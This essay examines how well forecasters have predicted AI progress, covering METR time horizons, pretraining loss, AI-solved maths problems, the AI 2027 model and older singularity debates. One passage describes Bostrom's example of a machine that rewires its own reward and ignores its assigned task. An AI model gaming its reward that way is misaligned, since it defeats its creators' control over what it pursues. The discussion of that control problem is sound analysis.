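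Part of the apparent change may come from the tests. METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, removing flawed ones and adding longer ones, and warned that the trend depends somewhat on the mix of tasks. People had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and METR estimated the times for the rest. It changed the tasks again in November. The best model of late 2025 had a horizon of about five hours on the earlier set. Doubling that every 3.6 months for a year would give 50 hours, not 27, so figures from the old and new tasks probably aren't comparable.

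The time a task takes people isn't a consistent measure of its difficulty for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of human time. So the step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. This may explain some of the fast progress before March 2025, when the best models were moving through that range, but it can't explain the progress in 2026, because they were already past it.

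Uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans affects the slope of the trend less than it affects the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and guessed completion times, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 per cent. But a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

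Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who works at METR, had the same trouble. In mid-January 2026 she forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range from 15 to 40. A model released in February scored about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66. In March she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and guessed over 100 hours instead, if anyone could still measure it. METR's 27 hours is close to her January forecast, but it may also be consistent with the March one, since the new tasks are harder. She had chosen a sensible measure and knew it well, but one new model led her to abandon her forecast for the year, and the measurement was too imprecise to show whether she should have.

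### A break that outsiders couldn't see

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then to solve problems and follow instructions. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text after the first stage. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss of the company's models on 22 November 2026, going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT.

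Two days later Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models on a sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

A forecaster outside OpenAI couldn't have extended this trend, or noticed that it had broken, because the company kept the figures to itself. Neither speed nor a poor choice of trend explains this kind of miss. Pachocki wrote that publishing the figures took some consideration, since they show competitors where OpenAI stands. Chislenko thought research organizations might one day build better models of the whole system, but the organizations with the best data have commercial reasons to hide it. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of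 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The break may also be less dramatic than it looks. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that the delayed improvements then arrived together. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had similarly described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If this is right, the steep stretch comes from OpenAI catching up, and progress should slow once the backlog is gone.

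Two years at the old average rate would account for a fall of only 0.044, and the new trend line falls that far in under four months. So the backlog explanation works only if OpenAI's problems had also held down the old average, or if the company added a great deal of computing power at the same time. gw suggests both. The next few models should help to settle it, because a backlog would speed up the fall only once.

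Other measures of the same models show no such break. METR researchers noted in December that two indices combining many test results, Epoch AI's ECI and METR's own MCI, had stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports their hypothesis that models differ in how well they use longer answers. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss figure also leaves out the second stage of training. That stage teaches a model to write code and solve science problems.

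Two forecasters with all the data could therefore have disagreed by a factor of seven about how much AI had sped up. That supports Chislenko's point that the apparent pace of change depends on the parameter one follows, though both parameters are still relevant. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any existing measure can settle such a question. Saying that progress is speeding up requires a scale whose steps all represent the same amount of improvement, as degrees do for temperature, and he argues that nobody has one for AI.

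### From school competitions to the Riemann hypothesis

The Forecasting Research Institute held a large forecasting tournament in 2022. Participants included specialists in the subjects of the questions and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. Several questions were about AI, and by the summer of 2025 the institute could compare the forecasts with what had happened. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

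| What AI had achieved by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9% | 21% |
| The score reached on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 7% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20% | 44% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2% | 9% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Chislenko's objection doesn't fit these misses, because the institute had picked measures that people still cared about three years later, and forecasters who extend a trend near its peak would have overestimated progress. The same participants did overestimate progress in some climate technologies. They seem to have expected something closer to an ordinary pace in every field, whether it was moving fast or slowly.

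The institute later began polling a standing panel of AI experts. In 2025 the panel's median member gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, equivalent to a constant chance of about 6 per cent a year. There are seven of these famous problems, and a foundation offered a million dollars for each. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, solved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November 2026.

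By then AI was solving open problems in bulk. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63 per cent as complete solutions and another 27 per cent as solutions of special cases. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the average was less than one a year. A forecaster extending that trend would have expected at most one in the six months, but the actual rate was around seventy times the earlier average.

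Mathematicians were astonished. Tim Santens, one of more than a hundred who sent in reactions for Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had considered one of the October results "complete science fiction". These reactions were collected afterwards and are not scored forecasts, but few people seem to have made forecasts that could be scored. People had tracked exam and competition results for years, but djbinder's count appeared only after the wave of solutions.

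A smooth improvement in a tracked measure can produce a jump like this. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps, and a model has the same chance of getting each step right. At 95 per cent per step, it completes fewer than one proof in a hundred. At 99 per cent it completes about 37 in a hundred, and at 99.9 per cent about 90. On a test of single steps, the model's score would rise by about five percentage points, and a forecaster could predict that gain correctly without expecting the model to solve any famous problem.

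Low computing costs made the jump larger. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of OpenAI's results took $100 to $1,000 of computing. A mathematician can work seriously on only a few problems at once, but at that price OpenAI could try about 4,000 and publish its successes. It made progress on about one in eleven.

The surprise in mathematics fits the trend-selection objection better than the other surprises do, because it came from something hardly anyone was forecasting. But it doesn't fit Chislenko's account of why people pick the wrong trends. The count that forecasters neglected had been flat for decades, and following it would have made the forecast worse. Forecasters lacked a way to predict solved problems from rising test scores. Speed made this worse, since AI went from school competitions to the Riemann hypothesis in about sixteen months, and mathematicians had little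 time to notice the connection and revise their expectations.

### Is METR's chart a favourite trend?

Chislenko's complaint about fashion clearly applies to METR's chart of AI time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople have posted and reposted the chart, often to suggest that AI will soon replace many office workers. The chart is based on tasks with answers that a computer can mostly check, which is often not true of real work.

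In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares the chart with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside the companies. He looks at the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. An extrapolation of METR's measure, based on Epoch AI's index, put that length at 26.7 hours for September. He calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. He says the gap had been growing since June.

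Some of this gap comes from the extrapolation and not from METR's tests. METR's own figure of 27 hours in November was for tasks that models complete only half the time, and the horizon at 80 per cent is always shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), posted on LessWrong, gives GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. If the same ratio held in November, METR's tests would imply a horizon of about five hours at 80 per cent. That is still about 25 times OpenAI's figure, a gap far too large to ignore.

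Other evidence supports this. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Developers had focused their training on both fields, where software can check the answers. METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these tasks, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful.

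This is the clearest case in recent AI of the mistake Chislenko described. People who wanted to predict AI's effect on office work expected too much because they extended a curve that measured something narrower, which they chose because it was steep and easy to measure. Forecasters could also have expected too little if they had used the same curve to predict AI's effect on programming or mathematics.

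### The argument over AI 2027

Some forecasters build models in which AI speeds up its own development. The best known is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, which describes a scenario where superhuman AI arrives in 2027. Lifland and several of his co-authors from November's update produced it, and the essayist Scott Alexander wrote much of the story. They thought 2027 was plausible, though none of them considered it the median date, and they published a model to support it.

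One version of the model started from the length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time, then about 15 minutes. The forecasters gave a probability of about 40 per cent to ordinary exponential growth, and about as much to a curve in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the second takes 4.1 and the third 3.6. The lengths of infinitely many doublings add up to only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The formula is

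horizon = 15 minutes / (1 − t/45)^6.6,

where t is the number of months since the start. This is a hyperbola like the population formula of 1960, and it becomes infinite after 45 months.

A computational physicist who examined the code in 2025 objected that the date of that infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the 10 per cent, not on the starting horizon. Another reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave mid-2026 as the most likely time for AI to surpass human programmers. The 10 per cent was one of the most influential numbers in the model, but it had little evidence behind it, and the first version treated it as certain. The following February, Pedersen fitted measures of the machines themselves and found no such infinity in any of them.

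The physicist's objections to the curve were sound, and for a while the data seemed to support them. GPT-5 appeared in August 2025 with a horizon of 25 minutes, while the curve on *AI 2027*'s chart reached four hours by the end of that year. A commenter on tdo's post called GPT-5's result strong evidence against the curve.

Forecasters then missed in the other direction, by underestimating the pace of progress. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times (summarized in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which put the world about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months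 earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a multiple that high by November less than a 4 per cent chance.

If METR's estimate is right, this is strong evidence that the forecasts missed because of speed. These forecasters had picked the variable that mattered most, and their model let AI speed up AI research, but they still underestimated that variable over three months. METR's estimate is uncertain, though, and much of the evidence for it is secret, so they may have been less wrong than they think. At the low end of METR's range, their summer forecast would look reasonable.

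Their revised forecast has the same weakness as the old one because it extends a recent acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does the same when she calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she calls the extrapolation naive. The physicist's objection applies here too, because a rate that has risen for a year or so fits many curves, and only some of them reach infinity.

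### When will the curve bend?

A common reply to such forecasts is that every exponential eventually becomes an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. Alexander (2026) accepts this in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* but argues that it helps only if you know when the curve will bend. Forecasters have often predicted the bend too early. In countries where birth rates were falling steadily, the United Nations kept predicting that they would level off. Official forecasters kept predicting a slowdown in the growth of solar power that didn't come. Early in 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted several curves to METR's chart and predicted a slowdown, but the next model released was far above their line.

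These are examples he chose to make a point, and *AI 2027*'s co-author has an interest in it. Stine's speed curve would make the opposite point just as well. His more useful suggestion is a default for people who don't understand what drives a trend. He calls it Lindy's Law: expect the trend to last about as long again as it has lasted already. If it has lasted a years, the chance that it survives another s years is

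a / (a + s).

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019. At an age of seven years (a = 7), the trend has an even chance of lasting another seven and a 22 per cent chance of ending within two.

The rule's forecast depends heavily on when we start counting the trend's age. Alexander says to start when the trend last changed shape. Progress in general has continued since 2019, but if February's break in pretraining loss is real, the present slope is only about ten months old. The rule then gives that slope an even chance of lasting another ten months and less than one chance in three of lasting two more years. Forecasters who count from 2019 and those who count from February are both applying the rule correctly, but to different trends.

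A forecaster also can't use the rule to predict whether a trend will speed up or slow down. METR's time-horizon trend and OpenAI's loss curve both became steeper, though people who argue about sigmoids usually ask how soon progress will slow. In March 2025, a forecaster could have correctly predicted that time horizons would stop doubling every seven months and still have underestimated their growth.

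## What can be foreseen without extending trends?

Forecasters who followed sensible AI trends still misjudged how steep those trends would become. Methods that don't use trends avoid this mistake, and people in and around the 1998 exchange proposed several. They reasoned from physical and mathematical limits, what intelligent agents want, designs for machines that nobody could yet build, and lists of possible outcomes.

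### What no mind can do

In his 1998 comment, Michael Nielsen, a physicist who studied quantum computing, considered a future event at least partly predictable if people can do better than giving every possibility the same probability. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody knew for certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very likely. By that standard, anyone who can rule out even a few possible futures for a world run by superhuman machines has predicted something about it.

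Nielsen ruled futures out by looking for things that no mind can do. Special relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past. Physicists have no evidence that this is possible and good reasons to think it isn't. So a superintelligence with outposts around other stars would almost certainly wait years for their replies. Another of Nielsen's examples is that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, which two groups showed in 1982. They used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so people may find more limits just by thinking harder about theories they already have.

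The light-speed limit was enough to rule out Stine's forecast of near-infinite speed when he made it in 1961. It would not have helped him predict the actual record, though, because light travels about 27,000 times faster than Apollo 10 did, and the record could have stopped anywhere between those speeds.

Nielsen also looked for limits in computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory a problem requires. His example was Succinct Circuit Value. The task is to work out the output of a circuit, a network of simple logic gates, from a compact set of rules for generating it. A few thousand bits of rules can describe more gates than the observable universe has atoms. Mathematicians have proved that, in the worst case, the time required grows exponentially with the length of the rules. Nielsen slightly overstated this result when he wrote that it also covers quantum computers.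 In 1998 nobody had ruled out a fast quantum method, though hardly anyone expected one.

Vinge had once suggested that any goal people could state and objectively measure might be attainable after the singularity. In his reply to Nielsen, he agreed that some clear goals are unattainable. But he told Benford that some barriers people regard as unchangeable may be misconceptions. Both remarks proved useful in October 2026.

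### The limits that fell in October

Nielsen noted in 1998 that complexity theorists had settled almost none of their main questions. He expected the answers to show what a dominant AI could and couldn't do. AI systems have now answered several of these questions. The table lists five, most of them from Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

| Question | Answer | Effect on known limits |
|---|---|---|
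| Is the Unique Games Conjecture true? | Yes | Adds one: for many optimization problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard |
| Can small quantum circuits of fixed depth tell whether a string has an odd number of 1s? | No | Adds one, for a very restricted kind of quantum computer |
| Does randomness help a computer with very little memory? | No | Adds one: random choices bring no extra power there |
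| Can a computer multiply two n-digit numbers in fewer than about n log n steps? | Yes, barely | Removes a barrier that had stood since the 1960s |
| Is the Exponential Time Hypothesis true? | No | Removes a supposed limit on solving logic puzzles |

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The P versus NP question is whether computers can also solve all those problems quickly. Fortnow (2026) wrote in *Open No More* that none of the results of 6 October brings an answer closer. The limit from the Unique Games Conjecture depends on this open question, because if P equals NP, computers can solve the optimization problems quickly.

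The last row of the table matters most for Nielsen's argument. The puzzle is called 3-SAT. It consists of a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find out whether any choice of true and false satisfies them all. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every method must take at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c greater than zero. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes about

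2^(constant × n log log n / √(log n))

steps. For large enough n, this is fewer than 2^(cn) whatever c is, so the hypothesis is false.

The formula has little practical effect so far. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, a puzzle with a million variables takes about 2^970,000 steps instead of 2^1,000,000, and older methods already take far fewer. People are still working on the argument, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler one within a month.

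Nielsen's argument still holds because he relied on a theorem. Someone who had included the Exponential Time Hypothesis in a list of limits on any superintelligence would have had to remove it this autumn, and until then few experts would have objected to its inclusion. Forecasters can rely on proved limits, but conjectured limits are informed opinions that a greater mind may overturn. Unfortunately, the proved limits concern problems that few people care about. Nielsen admitted that his constraints were arguably not very interesting, and he wasn't sure that anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop.

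### Predicting from goals

A club player can't guess a grandmaster's moves, but can confidently predict that the grandmaster will win. The club player only needs to know that the grandmaster is much stronger than the opponent and wants to win. The prediction fails if the grandmaster is secretly trying to lose, for example to please a child.

Bostrom applied this kind of reasoning to superintelligence. In his 1998 comment, he argued that the people who create a superintelligence will be able to influence its values, and that its technology will then let it reshape the world to fit them. To predict the result, a forecaster could ask what the creators are likely to value. Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy*, had set out the longer argument:

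1. As a civilization advances, it gains power over the world and understands better what that power will do.
2. It also learns to change its own desires, so the outcome depends increasingly on what it wants to want.
3. Its most influential members hold only a few of these ultimate desires.
4. Civilizations with the same ultimate desire approach much the same final state, wherever they start.

If all this is right, the future contains only one or a few "tracks", courses of development that a civilization is unlikely to leave once it has started along them. Bostrom called this the track hypothesis. He illustrated it with an admittedly ludicrous story in which one of two religions, A or B, takes over every civilization like ours and then converts as much of the universe as it can into objects of worship. Nobody in the story could predict which religion would win, but anyone who understood the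 situation could predict that the universe would end up in one of two states. For the real future he suggested six candidates "out of the hat", including maximum pleasure, maximum reproduction, and annihilation, which could happen even if nobody wanted it.

The method can predict an outcome but not when it will happen, and even the predicted outcome may be vague. Bostrom acknowledged that someone who knew a superintelligence's goal was to maximize pleasure might still be unable to work out what arrangement of matter would achieve it.

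Using the creators' wishes to predict which track the future will take also assumes that the creators can control the superintelligence. Bostrom wrote that it would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake, and that it would not change its most basic values. He found a superintelligence that wanted only to turn the universe into park benches implausible only because it was hard to imagine why anyone would build one.

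Bostrom's 1997 essay contains a reason to doubt that creators can easily control a machine. Suppose they want it to solve a physics problem and reward it with pleasure when it succeeds. If the machine can rewire itself, it will switch on the pleasure and ignore the physics. Bostrom's remedy was to make solving the problem the machine's ultimate goal, but he didn't explain how its creators would do that or check that they had succeeded. He devoted much of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to this difficulty. If creators can't reliably choose a machine's values, a forecaster who knows what they want still can't predict much about what the machine will do.

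Competition could make some behaviour predictable even if nobody knows the competitors' values. Suppose two rival superintelligences start out equal. One reinvests nearly everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other spends more on its pleasures and grows by 9 per cent. After a century the first is two and a half times as large as the second, and the gap keeps widening. An economist could predict this without understanding what either of them thinks about. Bostrom expected economic rationality to make some behaviour predictable, provided there were several independent agents, though he suspected there might be only one.

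Vinge reasoned from rivalry too. In his reply to Sandberg, he imagined two states with military programmes to build a superintelligence, each convinced that whoever finished first would win permanently. Each would spy on the other and speed up, until both took enormous risks in the final hours. He thought this might cause a real extinction. This forecast concerns the approach to the singularity, when people still make the decisions, and it depends on their motives rather than a growth curve.

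Bostrom's boldest forecast is that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He argued that a civilization can have more of whatever it values by settling other planets. No such expansion has reached Earth. Perhaps nobody close enough has started one, or perhaps the forecast is wrong. Bostrom also considered whether there might be a sound reason not to spread, which every superintelligence would find. If such a reason exists and people cannot find it, the forecast fails in the way the greater-mind explanation predicts.

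### What known physics permits

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler distinguished between what scientists will discover and what engineers could build under known scientific laws. He thought nobody could predict discoveries, because anyone who knew the content of a discovery would already have made it. But an engineer can calculate whether a machine would work long before anyone has the tools to make it.

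Drexler called this exploratory engineering. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) describes it as a way to find the *least* that future technology will be able to do, and gives his example of rockets. Early in the 20th century, people understood the physics of rocket propulsion well, but nobody had the metalworking skill or engineering experience to build large rockets.

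The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the key calculation in 1903:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(full mass / empty mass).

Getting into orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second. The ratio of the two is 2.14, so the full rocket must weigh e^2.14, or 8.5, times as much as the empty one, and about 88 per cent of its launch weight must be hydrogen and oxygen. That is difficult but breaks no physical law, and dropping empty tanks on the way up makes it easier.

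Tsiolkovsky could show that space flight was possible 54 years before Sputnik, when there was no trend in rocket speeds to extend. He couldn't have calculated the year it would happen. The Air Force officers who predicted the year correctly in 1953 did it by extending a curve, at a time when large rockets were already under development.

Nielsen's limits set an upper bound on what technology can do, and Drexler's designs set a lower bound. For the speed of human travel, the lower bound predicted better, since the record is still less than twice orbital speed. But a lower bound shows only what people could do if they tried. For example, O'Neill also had calculations to support his space colonies, but nobody funded one.

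Drexler's best-known design, the assembler, is harder to judge than a rocket. It is a molecular machine that would build almost anything by putting atoms and molecules in place. Forty years after he proposed it, nobody has built a general-purpose one. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that nobody could, because the machine's "fingers" would be too thick and too sticky to handle single atoms. Drexler answered that his design had no such fingers, and that living cells already build things with molecular machines. The method is supposed to settle what known physical law permits, yet two experts in the relevant science disagreed about it. The rocket equation is one line of algebra, while analyzing a machine with billions of interacting parts leaves far more room for mistakes.

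### Why nobody can know a discovery early

Drexler's point about discoveries has a longer history. The philosopher Karl Popper used it against what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws of development from which people can foretell its course. He gave the argument in the preface to his 1957 book *The Poverty of Historicism*:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
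2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mainly on its second premise, that we can't predict how knowledge will grow. Popper thought he could prove this by logic alone. If knowledge grows, people will know things tomorrow that they don't know today. Anyone who could state one of those things now would already know it, so it wouldn't be new tomorrow.

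This source of unpredictability is separate from both the pace of change and the choice of trends. Even if a world made only one important discovery a century, and its forecasters tracked every measure that matters, they still couldn't say what the next discovery would be.

Popper's argument also doesn't require a greater mind. He held that no predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. A superintelligence would therefore have a prediction horizon too. It might foresee human discoveries, as a teacher can foresee what a pupil will work out next, but not its own.

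Someone can correctly predict that a conjecture will prove true without foreseeing how it will be proved. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for many years towards a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and never doubted that the conjecture was true, though many of her colleagues did. When she read the AI's proof, she found that it relied on a completely new construction, which she called "alien craziness" in a message that Aaronson quotes.

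The date was no easier to foresee. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, lists his own forecasts. In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, and in 2016 he expected one by 2026. The second forecast came true, but by January 2026 he had abandoned it and thought a proof would take another 10 to 20 years. Some specialists did get a warning, through rumours about an AI proof. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that the rumours led three computer scientists to hurry to publish a milestone result of their own. This is consistent with Popper's argument, which doesn't rule out learning what somebody else already knows.

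Popper attacked the idea of historical laws, but he allowed predictions about what will happen under stated conditions, as in economics. In *The same old historicism, now on AI*, an essay on singularity forecasts, Perone argues that the "exponential laws" of futurists are the kind of historical law Popper attacked, and that their predictions have no scientific status. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a growth curve as inevitable. However, people can also predict the *effects* of discoveries without knowing their content. Farmer and Lafond could forecast the price of solar panels within a known margin of error without knowing what improvements engineers would invent.

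One reader who replied to Perone had spent years making five-year forecasts at Gartner, a technology research firm. He wrote that audits there found about 82 per cent of his team's information security forecasts to be right. He didn't list the forecasts, so they may have been easy. Still, no team could achieve a record close to that if growing knowledge made all forecasting hopeless. Popper's argument is strongest where what happens depends on the content of a discovery, as when a chemist finds a cheap way to store electricity.

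### Grids and warning signs

In the 1998 exchange, Mitchell Porter proposed organizing forecasts without choosing among them. He would collect every singularity scenario, including those in which it never happens, and find the assumptions on which they differ. Each assumption answers a question, and each question becomes one axis of a grid. Every existing scenario then has a cell, and an empty cell is a combination of answers that nobody has worked out.

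A small grid might cover whether superhuman minds arrive by 2030, whether the change is sudden or gradual, and whether there is one such mind or many. That makes eight cells but only five distinct outcomes, since the last two questions don't apply if no such minds arrive. Each new yes-or-no question doubles the number of cells, so ten questions give 1,024. Vinge replied that scenario planners often do better with three or four scenarios and a few wild cards. For the singularity, however, he liked the larger grid, and noted that a science-fiction writer could find stories in almost every cell.

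A grid like this might have helped Kahn and Wiener take the pocket phone more seriously, because one cell could have combined cheap communication with computers. But a grid contains only the questions somebody thought to ask, so it can't supply a concept that everyone lacks. It also gives no probabilities. Porter himself joked about this near the end of the September debate, announcing that he had discovered what would really happen at the singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin.

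Vinge used scenarios to find out what to watch for. A sign is useful only if it is more likely in one scenario than in another. Suppose someone gives the singularity a 50 per cent chance, and a sign is 90 per cent likely to appear if the singularity is coming but only 30 per cent likely if it isn't. Seeing the sign should raise the estimate to 75 per cent. If the sign were 80 per cent likely even without a singularity, seeing it should raise the estimate only to 53 per cent. Vinge gave no numbers, but he reasoned this way. For example, he dismissed large software failures as a weak sign that the singularity isn't coming, because some would happen even on the way to a singularity.

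His favourite sign, the one he gave More, was the rise of biological methods for building very large systems. He thought it might appear between 2008 and 2013. In 2012 a neural network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, but most of the world's large computer systems were still conventional software. The sign is much clearer now that the leading AI systems are neural networks and engineers have to investigate how they work. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a study of one called *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

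Vinge also expected people to trust such systems with their lives, as they had long trusted animals. Passengers now ride in driverless taxis that use neural networks to recognize what is on the road. He was several years early, and banks and airlines still depend on conventional programs, but this was a good forecast of a change in method, and he could not have made it from a chart of processor speeds. It is weaker as evidence that the singularity is coming, because neural networks might have come into wide use even if they were going to level off well below human ability.

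Another of his signs was that the most effective research organizations would no longer have a crippling shortage of scientists and engineers. This has partly happened in mathematics, where the shortage of people who can find proofs has eased, but there are now too few people to read the proofs. OpenAI released hundreds of results in one evening, and Aaronson wrote the next day that apparently humans had understood almost none of the proofs so far. Gasarch expects people to read them, correct them where necessary and write clearer versions, all of which will take time.

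Vinge's final sign was lasting technological unemployment, and he excluded jobs that move to other sectors. This sign takes time to confirm, because someone who loses a job to a machine may find another a year or two later.

### Fog instead of a wall

In his 1998 comment, Hanson wrote that he saw "no sharp horizon" blocking the view of everything beyond it. He thought foresight fades into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", and that new kinds of minds might thicken the fog somewhat.

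Nielsen's idea of prediction gives the image of fog a more exact meaning. Suppose a question has ten possible answers. The fog is fairly thin if a forecaster can give one of them a 60 per cent chance, thicker if she can give it only 20 per cent, and total if she has to give all ten the same chance. It is thicker over some questions than over others, and it needn't lift or thicken over all of them together. She can be almost certain that no superintelligence will signal faster than light, and she may have a reasonable idea of how rivals will compete, while knowing next to nothing about what they will discover. Vinge's wall, by contrast, would force her to give every possible answer the same chance on every question.

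Hanson and Sandberg also worried about how the word "unknowable" affects people who believe it. Sandberg thought the Transcension, in which people become something unrecognizable, was the most dangerous of his three meanings of "singularity" because it was the most overwhelming. He compared saying that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards to calling something the will of God, since both end the discussion. He thought the idea also made people feel helpless, as if the outcome were destiny. Hanson quoted the comparison with approval and called "unknowable" a mental block.

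A belief can discourage people and still be true, so this complaint doesn't refute the claim that prediction stops at the singularity. Bostrom's version is stronger. He wrote that if people could know nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to bring it about in a desirable way, because they couldn't anticipate what any present action would lead to. Vinge didn't accept that conclusion in practice. He told More that a slow transition would be much safer than a fast one and that he hoped for a slow one, which only makes sense if he could foresee at least that much.
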